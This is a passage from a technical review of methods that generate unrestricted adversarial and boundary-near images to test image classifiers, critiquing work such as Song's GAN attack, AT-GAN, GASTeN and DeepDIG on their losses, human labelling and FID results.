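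The search looks for the nearest code that changes the label, so it tends to end just past the decision boundary. Dimming the vertical stroke in one image of a 5 was enough to make LeNet, an early convolutional network, classify the image as a 3. A person can learn something about the classifier from this change, but not from a pattern of pixel noise.

Zhao and colleagues also used the distance from I(x) to z\* as a measure of robustness. On 100 MNIST test images, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.7%. The distance was larger for LeNet on 78 of the images. For scale, two random codes in this 64-dimensional space are typically about 11 apart. Across 80 classifiers of different sizes and training, those with higher test accuracy tended to have a larger average distance, so the measure could help rank classifiers without labelled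 data.

However, the distance can be small for a reason unrelated to the classifier. If the inverter reproduces a 5 badly and the classifier already labels the copy as a 3, the search succeeds at a distance of almost zero. A large distance is also ambiguous. A perfect classifier would change its label only when the digit had become another digit. The search would then return a correctly labelled 3 as an "adversarial example" for a 5.

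There are signs that this happened. In a small study with 13 responses to each question, people thought 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against LeNet. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes small latent changes preserve the class, and that some larger changes did not appear to. In another experiment, on photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the classification from church to tower by narrowing buildings, sharpening a roof or changing a tree into a tower, and in the last case "tower" is a reasonable label.

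### The label problem

Showing that a classifier mislabelled an image requires knowing the correct label. In a perturbation attack, a person has already labelled the source image, and the limit on pixel changes is small enough to justify giving the altered image the same label. An image generated from a latent code has no source image and no label of its own. Software testers call this lack of a known correct output the oracle problem.

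A class-conditional GAN provides a provisional label for each image it generates. Its generator takes a class as well as a latent code, so an image generated with class "5" can be treated as a 5. But generators make mistakes, and an attack searches for images where the classifier's prediction differs from the requested class. These will include clear 5s that the classifier gets wrong, but also failed 5s that it may have classified correctly.

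In their search for unrestricted adversarial examples, Song and colleagues dealt with this in two ways, through the loss and through human labelling. Their GAN has an auxiliary classifier A, trained together with the discriminator to recognise the class of real and generated images. For an intended class y and a target class t, they search for the code z that minimises

$$-\log F(G(z,y))_t \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\,|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log A(G(z,y))_y$$

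The first term falls as the classifier under test gets closer to predicting the wrong class. The second keeps each of the m coordinates of z within about ε of a random starting code z⁰. Without this term, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The third term keeps the image in its intended class. If that class is "5" and the auxiliary classifier gives it an output of 0.95, the term adds 0.05 (with λ₂ = 1). If the image becomes so similar to a "3" that this output falls to 0.05, the term adds 3.

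The method looks for images on which two classifiers disagree, and it relies on the auxiliary one being right. Song and colleagues expected the two networks' errors to be fairly unrelated but did not assume it, so they had five crowd workers label every image. Workers chose a digit, or "N/A" if the image was not legitimate or belonged to no class, and the majority vote set the label. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority agreed with the official label 99.6% of the time, so disagreement over generated digits is mostly due to the images rather than careless workers.

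The strictest test used certified networks, which are proven to resist perturbations below a given size on most images. Changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can fool one such network, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, on at most 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit that this network misclassified, and people saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them. The figure for a second certified network was 86.6%. The proofs still hold because they cover only small changes to given images.

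All these images fooled the classifier by construction, so the success rate measures only how often people saw the intended digit. That rate varied greatly by digit. On Wong and Kolter's network, people recognised 96.3% of the intended 8s but only 57.3% of the intended 1s. A plausible reason is that a 1 has so few strokes that almost any change large enough to mislead the classifier also misleads people.

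The majority vote also counts an image as a 5 when three workers chose "5" and two chose "3", just as it does when all five chose "5", although the first image may be ambiguous.

The targeted version succeeded 85.2% of the time, by the same human standard, against a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist perturbations. Song and colleagues then removed the images that people had rejected and tested other classifiers on the rest. A network with the same architecture but ordinary training labelled 95.1% of them correctly. The attack therefore transferred poorly, but the result supports the human labels, because another network would probably have got many more of the images wrong if most of them had been halfway between two digits.

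The images were less convincing as real handwriting. When people saw a generated digit next to a real one, they picked out the generated one 76.8% and 78.2% of the time for the two certified networks, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out PGD's images more often, 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, when its limit was large enough to reach similar success rates.

### Retraining the generator

Song's method leaves the generator unchanged and runs a new search for every image. Two groups instead retrained the generator so that nearly every latent code produces an image the classifier misclassifies.

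*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) first trains an ordinary class-conditional GAN, then copies its generator and retrains the copy with two losses. One rewards images that the classifier assigns to the wrong class, and the other penalises the distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image for the same latent code and class. The retraining does not use a discriminator.

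Once trained, AT-GAN produced 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, while Song's search took at least 2.5 minutes. Wang and colleagues reported a 91.4% success rate for AT-GAN against one network trained with PGD images, compared with 84.6% for Song's method and 5.9% for PGD. They call the results "non-constrained" adversarial examples, but the distance penalty is a soft constraint that resembles a pixel limit around a generated image. They also rely on this penalty to address the label problem, assuming that an image close to the original generator's 5 is still a 5 and that the original was a proper 5.

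In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) argue that this assumption is unlikely to hold for every image. Their method has no distance penalty and keeps the discriminator in training, so the generator may move far from its original images if the new ones still look real.

This proved difficult because the two goals conflict. When Dunn and colleagues trained a generator from scratch on both losses, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions: almost every step that made an image more adversarial made it less realistic. Starting from a fully trained GAN reduced the conflict. They also replaced the sum of the two losses with a product,

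$$s(L_{\text{GAN}})\cdot s(L_{\text{adv}}), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & l \le 0 \\ 2 + l & l > 0 \end{cases}$$

where L_adv is the lead of the intended class over the strongest wrong class, which is negative once the classifier errs. A lead of 3 gives s = 5, a tie gives 2 and a deficit of 3 gives 1.05. Beyond that point the generator gains almost nothing by making the classifier more confident in its error.

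Even so, the share of misclassified images tended to approach 100% quickly, while the images became so visibly unrealistic that their correct labels were no longer certain. Dunn and colleagues therefore used the combined loss in only a fraction of training steps, chosen at random, and the ordinary GAN loss in the rest. Lowering this fraction makes the images more realistic but reduces how many are misclassified.

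They then asked crowd workers to label images made against Wong and Kolter's network. For untargeted attacks, people saw the intended digit in 80% of the misclassified images. Images from an ordinary GAN, without any attack training, rarely fooled the network, and when they did, people saw the intended digit only 66% of the time. Since people also didn't see the intended digit in about a third of these apparent errors, anyone who collects misclassified images from a conditional GAN without a human check will collect many of the generator's failures too.

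Dunn and colleagues also tested adversarial training. In each round they retrained the GAN against the current classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the classifier's training set, and trained the classifier until it labelled nearly all of them as intended. After 30 rounds, a newly retrained generator could still fool the classifier more than 80% of the time, while similar training quickly stopped Song's attack, whose generator never changes. People did not label the images in this experiment. If around a fifth had the wrong label, as in the human check, the classifier was trained on some wrong labels, and the attack's success rate included some images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

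The drift was greater on ImageNet. Retraining BigGAN, a large generator of photographs, for only 40 steps made more than 99% of its images fool the classifier. In the harder targeted attacks, the Inception Score, a measure of image quality (higher is better), typically fell from 70 to about 12. People checked only the MNIST images, so it is unknown how many of these photographs still showed a recognisable object of the intended class.

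### Changing features inside the generator

The early layers of a GAN's generator tend to control objects and layout, and the later layers colours, edges and textures. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) changed the outputs of layers inside the generator instead of the latent code. They generated an image with BigGAN, for example of a palace, and checked that the classifier recognised it. They then used gradients to adjust the outputs of the first six layers until the classifier confidently assigned the image to another class. Because the search starts from adjustments of zero and stops at the first success, the changes to the layer outputs stay fairly small.

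To test whether the method finds real faults, Dunn and colleagues trained eight classifiers with chosen faults. One labelled buildings as palaces under a clear sky and castles under a cloudy one. In 200 tests split between the two directions, the sky became visibly cloudier in 67% of cases when the method turned palaces into "castles", and it cleared in 73% of the reverse cases. The corresponding figures were 94% and 88% for a classifier that separated alps from volcanoes by colour saturation, but only 15% and 16% for one that separated coffee mugs from cups by the side of the handle.

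The researchers judged these images themselves. The low figures are hard to interpret without a count for a classifier that lacks the fault, because a handle may also move by accident. Still, a pixel-level test could not have revealed the cloudy-sky fault, because it makes only changes too small to notice and so cannot add clouds to a sky.

The method also found at least 200 failures for each tested pair of classes on EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. These failures had no simple explanation such as clouds. To check that they were not just another form of the known weakness to pixel noise, Dunn and colleagues tested the images on two networks trained to resist such noise. These networks correctly labelled 56% and 53% of the pixel-perturbed images made to fool EfficientNet-B4, but only 27% and 24% of the images with changed features.

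Wrong labels could explain part of this gap. Each changed image keeps the label of the image it started from, and in the group's earlier experiments, people agreed with that label about 80% of the time. If the other 20% all counted as errors, accuracy on the correctly labelled images would be about 34% instead of 27%, still far below 56%. In a second comparison, with images made against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same correction shrinks the gap from 11 points to about 5, which makes that result weaker.

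Dunn and colleagues argue that the images need not be realistic for this purpose. If a classifier labels an odd-looking palace correctly but then labels it a castle because clouds have appeared, comparing the two images reveals the fault, as long as people can still recognise the palace in both. A pair of images is therefore better evidence than a single one.

### Pairs of nearby images

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, built such a comparison into their definition. An image G(z) is a realistic adversarial example if there is another code z′ with

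$$\|z - z'\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad C(G(z)) \neq C(G(z'))$$

The goal is to find two nearby latent codes whose images the classifier labels differently. For generated 8s, the black-box search starts with a random code, tries ten small random changes, and keeps the one that most raises the classifier's score for "3", repeating this for up to 16 steps. A white-box version follows the gradient instead. Both found examples in less than a minute.

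The definition requires only that the decision boundary pass between two similar images, whatever their correct labels, and this is not always a fault. If one generator makes both 8s and 3s and its latent code moves gradually from a clear 8 to a clear 3, even a perfect classifier has to change its answer somewhere along the way. The two images on either side of that point meet the definition, although both may be ambiguous.

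Fijalkow and Gupta reduce this problem by using a separate generator for each digit. If every image from the generator of 8s is an 8, any other label from a classifier must be an error. They tested that condition by showing 100 generated digits to five people, who identified 96 correctly. Eight classifiers agreed with the intended digit on 97.8% to 99.6% of images from the basic GANs, slightly more often than people did in this small sample. Many of the disagreements may therefore come from poor images rather than classifier errors.

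In their 2019 paper, Dunn and colleagues made a related objection to a method by Hanbin Hu and others that searches directly for pairs of nearby inputs. If the search starts from a random point, the pair almost certainly shows nothing that has a correct label. Starting from a known image makes the label meaningful, but the search is then no longer unrestricted.

### The Latent Transfer Attack

Recent work again starts from known images but still searches in latent space. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, March 2026) uses the variational autoencoder (VAE) from the image generator Stable Diffusion instead of a GAN, and doesn't run the diffusion process. The VAE's encoder compresses an image into a latent code, which is the role of Zhao's inverter, and its decoder turns the code back into an image.

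Starting from the code of a photograph x with label y, the attack adjusts z over 150 steps to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\ell\big(F(\tau(\mathrm{Dec}(z))),\,y\big)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,|\mathrm{Dec}(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon\big)$$

The first term raises the loss of a surrogate classifier, averaged over random resizing and cropping τ so that the effect persists when images are preprocessed differently. The second term penalises pixel changes beyond ε = 16/255 but does not forbid them. Every ten steps, the method also smooths the accumulated change to the latent code, which removes small artefacts. The decoder turns latent changes into broad, soft changes in the image instead of fine noise. Shaar and colleagues suggest that such changes affect features shared by different kinds of network.

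With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the Latent Transfer Attack succeeded 89.9% of the time on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, averaged over nine classifiers including ResNet-50 itself. P2FA, the best of seven other attacks, averaged 83.4%. All of the Latent Transfer Attack's advantage over P2FA came from the four transformers, where it averaged 86.5% and the next-best attack, BFA, averaged 72.8%. P2FA did better on all four unseen convolutional networks, by 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points. The Latent Transfer Attack also got past the purification defence DiffPure 63.9% of the time, compared with 35.5% for the best of the other attacks.

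The comparison leaves out OPS, which did about 19 points better on a ViT and 25 points better against DiffPure in the February 2026 benchmark. The two studies used different test images and implementations, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they don't support a claim that latent search transfers best.

A bigger concern is that some of the images, probably many, must exceed the pixel limit, which gives the attack an advantage over methods that enforce it strictly. Peak signal-to-noise ratio falls as the changes to an image grow, and it cannot be below about 24 decibels if every pixel stays within 16/255 of the original. Shaar and colleagues report an average of 22.3 decibels. Removing the smoothing raised average success to 98.2% but lowered the ratio to 19.8 decibels.

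Eight participants judged single images as original or modified. They accepted 91.5% of the untouched photographs as original, but only 19.0% of the GAN attack's images. They accepted 57.0% of the images from DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model, but that attack transferred much less well. The participants did not have to name what the images showed. The GAN attack gives each image the label of its source photograph, and because the changes are so visible, those labels also need a human check.

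## Training a GAN to produce images a classifier cannot decide on

An attacker who trains a generator against a frozen classifier rewards the generator when the classifier is wrong. To produce images the classifier cannot decide on, one can use the same networks but reward the generator when the classifier outputs 0.5.

Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023) proposed *GASTeN* (generative adversarial stress test networks), which trains a GAN to produce images a given classifier cannot decide on. They wanted to help people understand the classifier, and images near the frontier between two classes are useful for that. Researchers had previously used GANs mostly to make extra training data. The paper cites AdvGAN, AT-GAN and the attacks by Zhao, Song and Dunn. Its loss has the same general form as AdvGAN's, with a GAN term for realism and a weighted term for the classifier's output.

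### GASTeN's two training steps

*GASTeNv2* (Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, 2024), which revises GASTeN, also describes the original method. GASTeN first trains an ordinary GAN on real images of two classes, such as 5s and 3s. This GAN is a DCGAN, a common design built from convolutional layers. The classifier is not used yet, and the generator learns to make plain 5s and 3s.

In the second step, training continues with the classifier's output in the generator's loss. If p is the output for "5" on the generated image G(z), the generator minimises

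$$-\log D(G(z)) + \alpha\,|p - 0.5|$$

averaged over many latent codes z. The first term is the usual generator loss, which falls as the discriminator D gives the image a higher probability of being real. The second is the confusion distance, multiplied by a weight α.

Suppose the generator could make either of two images from the same code. One is a plain 5, with p = 0.98 and a discriminator output of 0.5. The other is a hybrid of a 5 and a 3, with p = 0.55 and a discriminator output of 0.2. With α = 1, the plain 5 has a loss of 1.17 and the hybrid has a loss of 1.66, so training favours the plain 5. Raising α to 20 changes the losses to 10.3 and 2.6, so training favours the hybrid.

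A generator trained on the second term alone, without the discriminator, could reach p = 0.5 with images that show no digit. Pre-training also helps, as it did in Dunn and colleagues' attack, because the generator's images already look like digits when it starts moving them toward the boundary.

Cunha and colleagues tested GASTeN on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The generated images lay closer to the boundary than real ones and still looked realistic, and some were confusing even to people. However, the researchers struggled to get a low average confusion distance (ACD) and a low FID at the same time, and concluded that this might not always be possible.

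The results for 8s against 0s show how far a generator can remain from the boundary. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Model Performance* (de Jong, 2024) reports that the original work reached an ACD of 0.42 and an FID of 12.71 on this pair. The confusion distance cannot exceed 0.5, and an ACD of 0.42 corresponds to a typical output of about 0.92 or 0.08. An automated search for better training settings lowered the ACD to 0.34 and the FID to 10.12, so some of the original weakness came from the small number of settings Cunha and colleagues had tried, a limitation they acknowledged. But even an ACD of 0.34 corresponds to a typical output of 0.84 or 0.16.

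### The Gaussian loss is a squared error

Teixeira and colleagues replaced the confusion distance with a loss based on the Gaussian distribution. With a chosen variance σ², the new term is

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{(p-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This formula is normally used to train a network that predicts a variance along with each value. The logarithm then stops the network from predicting a huge variance to make its errors look small. In GASTeNv2, the variance is a constant set before training, so the logarithm is a constant too and has no effect on the generator. The rest is a scaled squared error:

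$$\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma^2}\,(p-0.5)^2$$

The weight α and the variance σ² therefore affect the loss only through their ratio. The loss is 50(p − 0.5)² both for α = 1 with σ² = 0.01 and for α = 0.5 with σ² = 0.005. Teixeira and colleagues included both pairs in the six settings they tested, so they tested five different losses.

The formula printed in GASTeNv2 lacks the outer brackets, so as written, α multiplies only the constant and has no effect. *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs* (Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, includes them.

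The two losses differ in how hard they pull an image towards the boundary. The slope of the confusion distance term is α at every output except 0.5, where the direction flips and the slope is undefined. The slope of the Gaussian term is

$$\frac{\alpha\,(p-0.5)}{\sigma^2}$$

which shrinks to zero as the image approaches the boundary. The table compares the slopes for α = 20 in the confusion distance loss with those for α = 1 and σ² = 0.01 in the Gaussian loss. All of them pull towards 0.5.

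| Output for "5" | Confusion distance, slope per unit of output | Gaussian, slope per unit of output | Confusion distance, slope per point of logit lead | Gaussian, slope per point of logit lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 20 | 48 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | undefined | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Suppose moving an image towards the boundary makes it less realistic, and the GAN term pushes it back with a constant slope of 10 per unit of output. The confusion distance pulls it towards the boundary with a slope of 20 at every output, so the image ends up at 0.5. The Gaussian loss has a slope of 10 at an output of 0.6, so the image settles there. If the GAN term pushes back with a slope of 25, the confusion distance is too weak at every output and the image stays a clear 5, while the Gaussian loss still brings it to 0.75. Real discriminators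 don't push with a constant slope, but in general the confusion distance tends to move an image all the way to the boundary or hardly at all, while the Gaussian loss tends to leave it partway.

The last two columns include the effect of the classifier's final softmax function. The generator can change the output only by changing the image, which changes the logits. When the output is already close to 1, a change in the logits barely affects it. At 0.98, the output changes at a rate of only about 0.02 (0.98 × 0.02) per point of logit lead, so both losses give the generator a weak gradient. At 0.999, both slopes are 0.05 or less. A plain 5 that the classifier scores with very high confidence is the furthest from the boundary, but it receives almost no gradient towards it from either loss.

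Teixeira and colleagues describe the variance as a tolerance around the boundary. With σ² = 0.01, they expect 68.2% of the outputs to fall between 0.4 and 0.6, as they would under a Gaussian distribution centred on 0.5. But minimising the loss would not produce this distribution, because the loss is lowest when every image has an output of exactly 0.5. Any spread comes from the opposing effect of the GAN term. A larger variance gives more tolerance only because it weakens the loss's push towards 0.5, and a smaller α has the same effect. With σ² = 0.005, a Gaussian distribution would put 84% of the outputs between 0.4 and 0.6, but in the experiments below, generators trained with that variance put 51% to 66% there.

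They also suggest that the variance setting helps avoid mode collapse. But the loss scores each image separately, so a generator that made the same hybrid from every latent code could satisfy it perfectly, and only the discriminator discourages this.

The loss can be centred on values other than 0.5. Teixeira and colleagues point out that a centre of 1 would reward images that the classifier assigns to one class with full confidence, and that other values would reward other levels of confidence.

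### The restored layers

As a second change, Teixeira and colleagues restored the first convolutional layer of DCGAN's generator and the last convolutional layer of its discriminator, both of which Cunha and colleagues had replaced with linear layers.

It isn't obvious why this should matter, though the results differ a great deal between the two versions. In the usual DCGAN code, the generator's first filter covers that layer's whole output and the discriminator's last filter covers that layer's whole input, so both layers compute the same kind of weighted sums as a linear layer. The two versions may also have differed in their initial weights, layer sizes or the normalisation between layers, and GASTeNv2 does not test these separately.

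### The 5-against-3 experiment

Teixeira and colleagues trained three small classifiers to separate 5s from 3s, using one pass through the training data for each. Each classifier had two convolutional blocks, with one, two or four filters in the first block and twice as many in the second. Their accuracies were 91.85%, 94.37% and 96.32%. On the easier pair of 7s and 1s, the same designs reached 97.55% to 99.12%.

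They then trained a generator against each classifier for every combination of settings. They pre-trained the GAN for 5 or 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and trained every version for 40 epochs. For the confusion distance, α was 20, 25 or 30. For the Gaussian loss, α was 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and the variance was 0.01 or 0.005. They tested the Gaussian loss only with the restored layers.

For each classifier and version, they picked the setting with the lowest ACD, generated 10,000 images and counted those for which the classifier's output was between 0.4 and 0.6. The table gives the results for 5s against 3s. Its ACD values come from the comparison of settings.

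| Filters | Version | ACD | Images between 0.4 and 0.6 | FID, all images | FID, images between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | original layers, confusion distance | 0.221 | 2,620 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| 1 | restored layers, confusion distance | 0.083 | 6,756 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| 1 | restored layers, Gaussian loss | 0.081 | 6,613 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| 2 | original layers, confusion distance | 0.290 | 2,021 | 7.8 | – |
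| 2 | restored layers, confusion distance | 0.116 | 4,777 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
| 2 | restored layers, Gaussian loss | 0.103 | 5,482 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 4 | original layers, confusion distance | 0.331 | 1,579 | 11.8 | – |
| 4 | restored layers, confusion distance | 0.127 | 4,595 | 24.7 | 24.1 |
| 4 | restored layers, Gaussian loss | 0.110 | 5,074 | 32.8 | 32.2 |

With the restored layers, 2.4 to 2.9 times as many images landed near the boundary, but the FID, for which lower is better, was 2 to 3.5 times as high. The abstract of GASTeNv2 says that the original architecture yields the "highest" FID scores, but according to the paper's tables it has the lowest.

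Teixeira and colleagues conclude that the restored layers are superior, mainly because they produce more images near the boundary and because the FID hardly changes when one keeps only those images. The first advantage is smaller than it looks, because generating extra images takes very little compute. Someone who needs 6,756 images near the boundary of the smallest classifier can generate about 25,800 with the original version and keep only those near the boundary. The kept images would also match real digits better, with an FID of about 9 instead of 20.

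The two missing FID values have a similar remedy. The calculation needed at least 2,048 images, and the original version produced on average 2,021 for the middle classifier and 1,579 for the largest. Drawing about 10,200 images for the middle classifier and 13,000 for the largest, instead of 10,000, would have been enough. Without these values, the FID of images near the boundary can be compared only for the smallest classifier. FID also tends to be higher for smaller samples, so the smaller number of images may explain part of the rise from 5.8 to 9.2.

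Changing the loss had a less consistent effect. With the restored layers, the Gaussian loss put 705 more images near the boundary than the confusion distance did for the middle classifier and 479 more for the largest, but 143 fewer for the smallest. Its FID was 6 to 8 points higher in all three cases. On the smallest classifier, the Gaussian loss had a slightly lower ACD despite having fewer images between 0.4 and 0.6. This fits the slopes of the two losses, because the Gaussian loss pulls harder on distant images and more gently on close ones. Teixeira and colleagues say the new loss does not immediately outperform the old one, but they prefer it because its tolerance is adjustable.

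For all three classifiers, the selected Gaussian setting was α = 1 with σ² = 0.005, the strongest pull tested. The best setting may therefore lie outside the tested range. Among the versions with restored layers, the Gaussian loss reached the lowest ACD and the lowest FID, but at different settings.

The reported variation between runs also does not indicate how much the results would change if the GAN were retrained. Each count is an average over three runs, and for the smallest classifier with restored layers the standard deviation was only 2.6 images. Repeatedly drawing 10,000 random images from a single generator would typically give a standard deviation of about 47 images, and retraining a GAN from scratch usually changes the results by more than that. The three runs were therefore probably repeated samples from one trained generator.

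Evidence about mode collapse is also limited. Two of the 18 generators with the original layers collapsed on 7s and 1s, both with α = 30, and none collapsed on 5s and 3s. No generator with restored layers collapsed, whichever loss it used. The restored layers may be more stable, but these results are not evidence that the Gaussian loss helps prevent collapse.

### Why realism and closeness to the boundary conflict

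Most real 5s and 3s are easy to tell apart, so a generator that imitated them perfectly would make few images that the classifier scores near 0.5. To make more, it has to produce shapes that are rare in the training data, and the discriminator can learn to recognise those shapes as generated. These shapes also raise FID.

The conflict should be stronger with a better classifier, which leaves fewer real digits near its boundary. Consistent with this, the share of images that the classifier scored between 0.4 and 0.6 with the original layers fell from 26% for the smallest classifier to 16% for the largest, while the FID doubled.

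Researchers who use the method have to decide how much realism to give up. In GASTeNv2, Teixeira and colleagues prioritized a low ACD as long as the FID remained reasonable, but they didn't specify a limit. In *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, which replaces the single classifier with the average of many, they prioritized FID.

Neither number measures whether people find the images ambiguous. The smallest classifier gets about 8% of real digits wrong, so some of the images near its boundary may be clear 5s. Such images would help keep the FID low, whereas good hybrids would raise it. The original version's score of 9.2 could therefore mean that its images are better drawn, or that more of them are plain digits that the classifier handles poorly.

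GASTeNv2 also does not report how many images a GAN trained without the boundary term produces between 0.4 and 0.6. Some of the 2,620 images would have fallen in that range anyway, so it is unclear how many the second training step added.

Teixeira and colleagues judged ambiguity by looking at rows of generated digits sorted by the classifier's output. They found the images at 0.5 realistic and ambiguous, and of very similar quality for the original and restored layers, despite the large difference in FID. They did not have other people label the images. Asking several people to choose between "5", "3" and "neither", much as Song and colleagues did with adversarial images, would show how often people disagree about the digits.

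The option "neither" is important because the classifier has only two classes. On a seven-segment display, the strokes of a 5 and a 3 together form a 9. A handwritten digit with both sets of strokes could get an output of 0.5 from the 5-against-3 classifier and still look clearly like a 9 to people. A discriminator trained only on 5s and 3s should discourage clear 9s, but the boundary term rewards the generator for moving towards them.

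Both GASTeN and GASTeNv2 work with only two classes. With ten, a researcher would have to choose which two the classifier should score equally and keep the scores of the other eight lower. The images were small and greyscale, which makes them easy for a GAN to learn and for non-specialists to inspect. It is therefore hard to tell from these experiments how severe the trade-off would be for detailed photographs.

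### The Boundary-Seeking GAN

*Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) describes an older method with a similar name but a different purpose. It trains a generator to reach the decision boundary of the GAN's own discriminator. No other classifier is involved, and an image that is clearly a 5 can lie on that boundary.

The method relies on a property of the best possible discriminator. From its output D(x) one can calculate how common an image is among real images relative to generated ones:

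$$w(x) = \frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

If w is 4, the image is four times as common in the real data as in the generator's output, and the generator should produce it more often. If w is 1 everywhere, the two distributions match. In practice, the discriminator only approximates this ratio.

Hjelm and colleagues developed the method mainly for discrete data, such as text or images with only black and white pixels. An ordinary GAN cannot learn from such data by passing gradients through the discriminator, because a tiny change in the generator usually changes no letter or pixel. Their generator instead outputs probabilities, from which they draw several samples for each latent code. Training then makes each sample more likely in proportion to its weight w. If the discriminator's outputs for three samples are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the weights are 0.25, 1 and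 4, and the third sample receives 76% of the total weight.

For ordinary images, gradients can pass through the discriminator, and the generator minimises a simpler loss:

$$\left(\log\frac{D(G(z))}{1-D(G(z))}\right)^2$$

The expression inside the brackets is the discriminator's logit. The loss is zero at D = 0.5 and about 4 at both 0.88 and 0.12. The usual generator loss keeps falling as D approaches 1, which can encourage mode collapse, whereas the squared logit rises once D passes 0.5.

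This made training more stable in a deliberately difficult test, in which Hjelm and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and updated the generator five times for every update of the discriminator. The boundary-seeking loss produced reasonable images after fewer epochs than two standard losses. It made less difference in ordinary training. On a set of celebrity faces, they obtained images of similar quality without it, as long as they used a penalty that limits the discriminator's gradients.

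The two methods aim at different boundaries, but the squared logit would also address a weakness of the GASTeN losses. The Gaussian loss squares the distance between the classifier's output and 0.5, and its gradient with respect to the logits almost vanishes for images with an output near 0 or 1. A loss that squared the difference between the classifier's two logits would also be lowest at the decision boundary, but its gradient would grow as the image moved further away. Whether this would produce more ambiguous digits or only more digits with an output of 0.5 would depend on the discriminator, and people would need to check the images.

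## Finding the decision boundary by search

GASTeN trains a new generator for each classifier and pair of classes. A tester can instead use an existing generator and search its latent codes for images near the boundary, or start from ordinary images and move along a line towards the boundary. Searching avoids most of the training but usually takes more computation per image.

### Bisecting between two adversarial images

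Suppose the classifier labels one image "5" and another "3". Averaging them pixel by pixel gives an image halfway between, which replaces whichever of the two has the same label. Each repetition halves the remaining distance. With two classes, this bisection always finds a tie, because the output changes continuously along the line between the images and has to pass 0.5 somewhere. With ten classes, the classifier may label an average "8", which matches neither image, and the search fails.

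Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, make bisection the last step of a method called DeepDIG. Before bisecting, they create two similar images on opposite sides of the boundary. To get from class s to class t, they train an autoencoder A₁, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, to minimise

$$\sum_{x}\Big(\|x - A_1(x)\|_2^2 + \alpha\, H\big(f(A_1(x)),\, t\big)\Big)$$

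over training images x of class s, where H is the cross-entropy and f the classifier. This is close to Baluja and Fischer's loss, and it turns a 5 into a similar image that the classifier labels "3". A second autoencoder, A₂, takes that image and learns, with s as its target, to change the label back to "5". DeepDIG then bisects between the outputs of A₁ and A₂ until the classifier's scores for the two classes differ by less than 0.0001. If the output changed evenly along the line, this would take at most 15 halvings.

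Karimi and colleagues compared DeepDIG with two kinds of bisection. One ran between random training images of the two classes, and the other ran between each image and its nearest neighbour across the boundary, with distance measured in the classifier's internal features. They used 1s and 2s from MNIST, and cars and birds from CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of bisections that ended in a tie.

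| Starting images | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDIG | 98.7 | 99.2 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Random pairs | 79.3 | 48.5 | 12.1 | 14.0 |
| Nearest pairs | 86.5 | 22.5 | 13.6 | 38.5 |

DeepDIG's line is short and lies close to the boundary, so it is less likely to enter a third class. Its images also look like ordinary members of the class they started from, whereas averages of unrelated pictures look like double exposures, such as a pullover laid over a pair of trousers. Karimi and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted boundary images that resemble real ones. It is a drawback for someone who wants ambiguous images, because an image that is still plainly a 2 is only a low-confidence sample, even if the classifier's scores are tied.

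DeepDIG also requires training, with two autoencoders for each pair of classes in each direction. Karimi and colleagues covered all 45 pairs of MNIST digits for one classifier, which takes 180 autoencoders, though each is small.

They used the resulting images to measure how convoluted a boundary is. They drew straight lines between boundary images, classified points along each line, and counted how often the label changed. The rate was 0.037 changes per point for the convolutional MNIST network and 0.018 for the fully connected one. With 100 points per line, that would be about four changes against two. They suggested that a developer might prefer the fully connected network for its simpler boundary, although its accuracy was lower (97.6% against 98.8%). They did not test whether the simpler boundary has any practical benefit.

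### Sampling images with a chosen confidence

Bisection stops at the first tie it meets. With Bayes-TrEx, a user can choose any confidence and draw many realistic images that the classifier scores at about that level. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, treat this as sampling from a probability distribution over latent codes. For two classes, a target output c and a generator G whose codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the density is

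$$\pi(z) \;\propto\; e^{-\|z\|^2/2}\; e^{-(p-c)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

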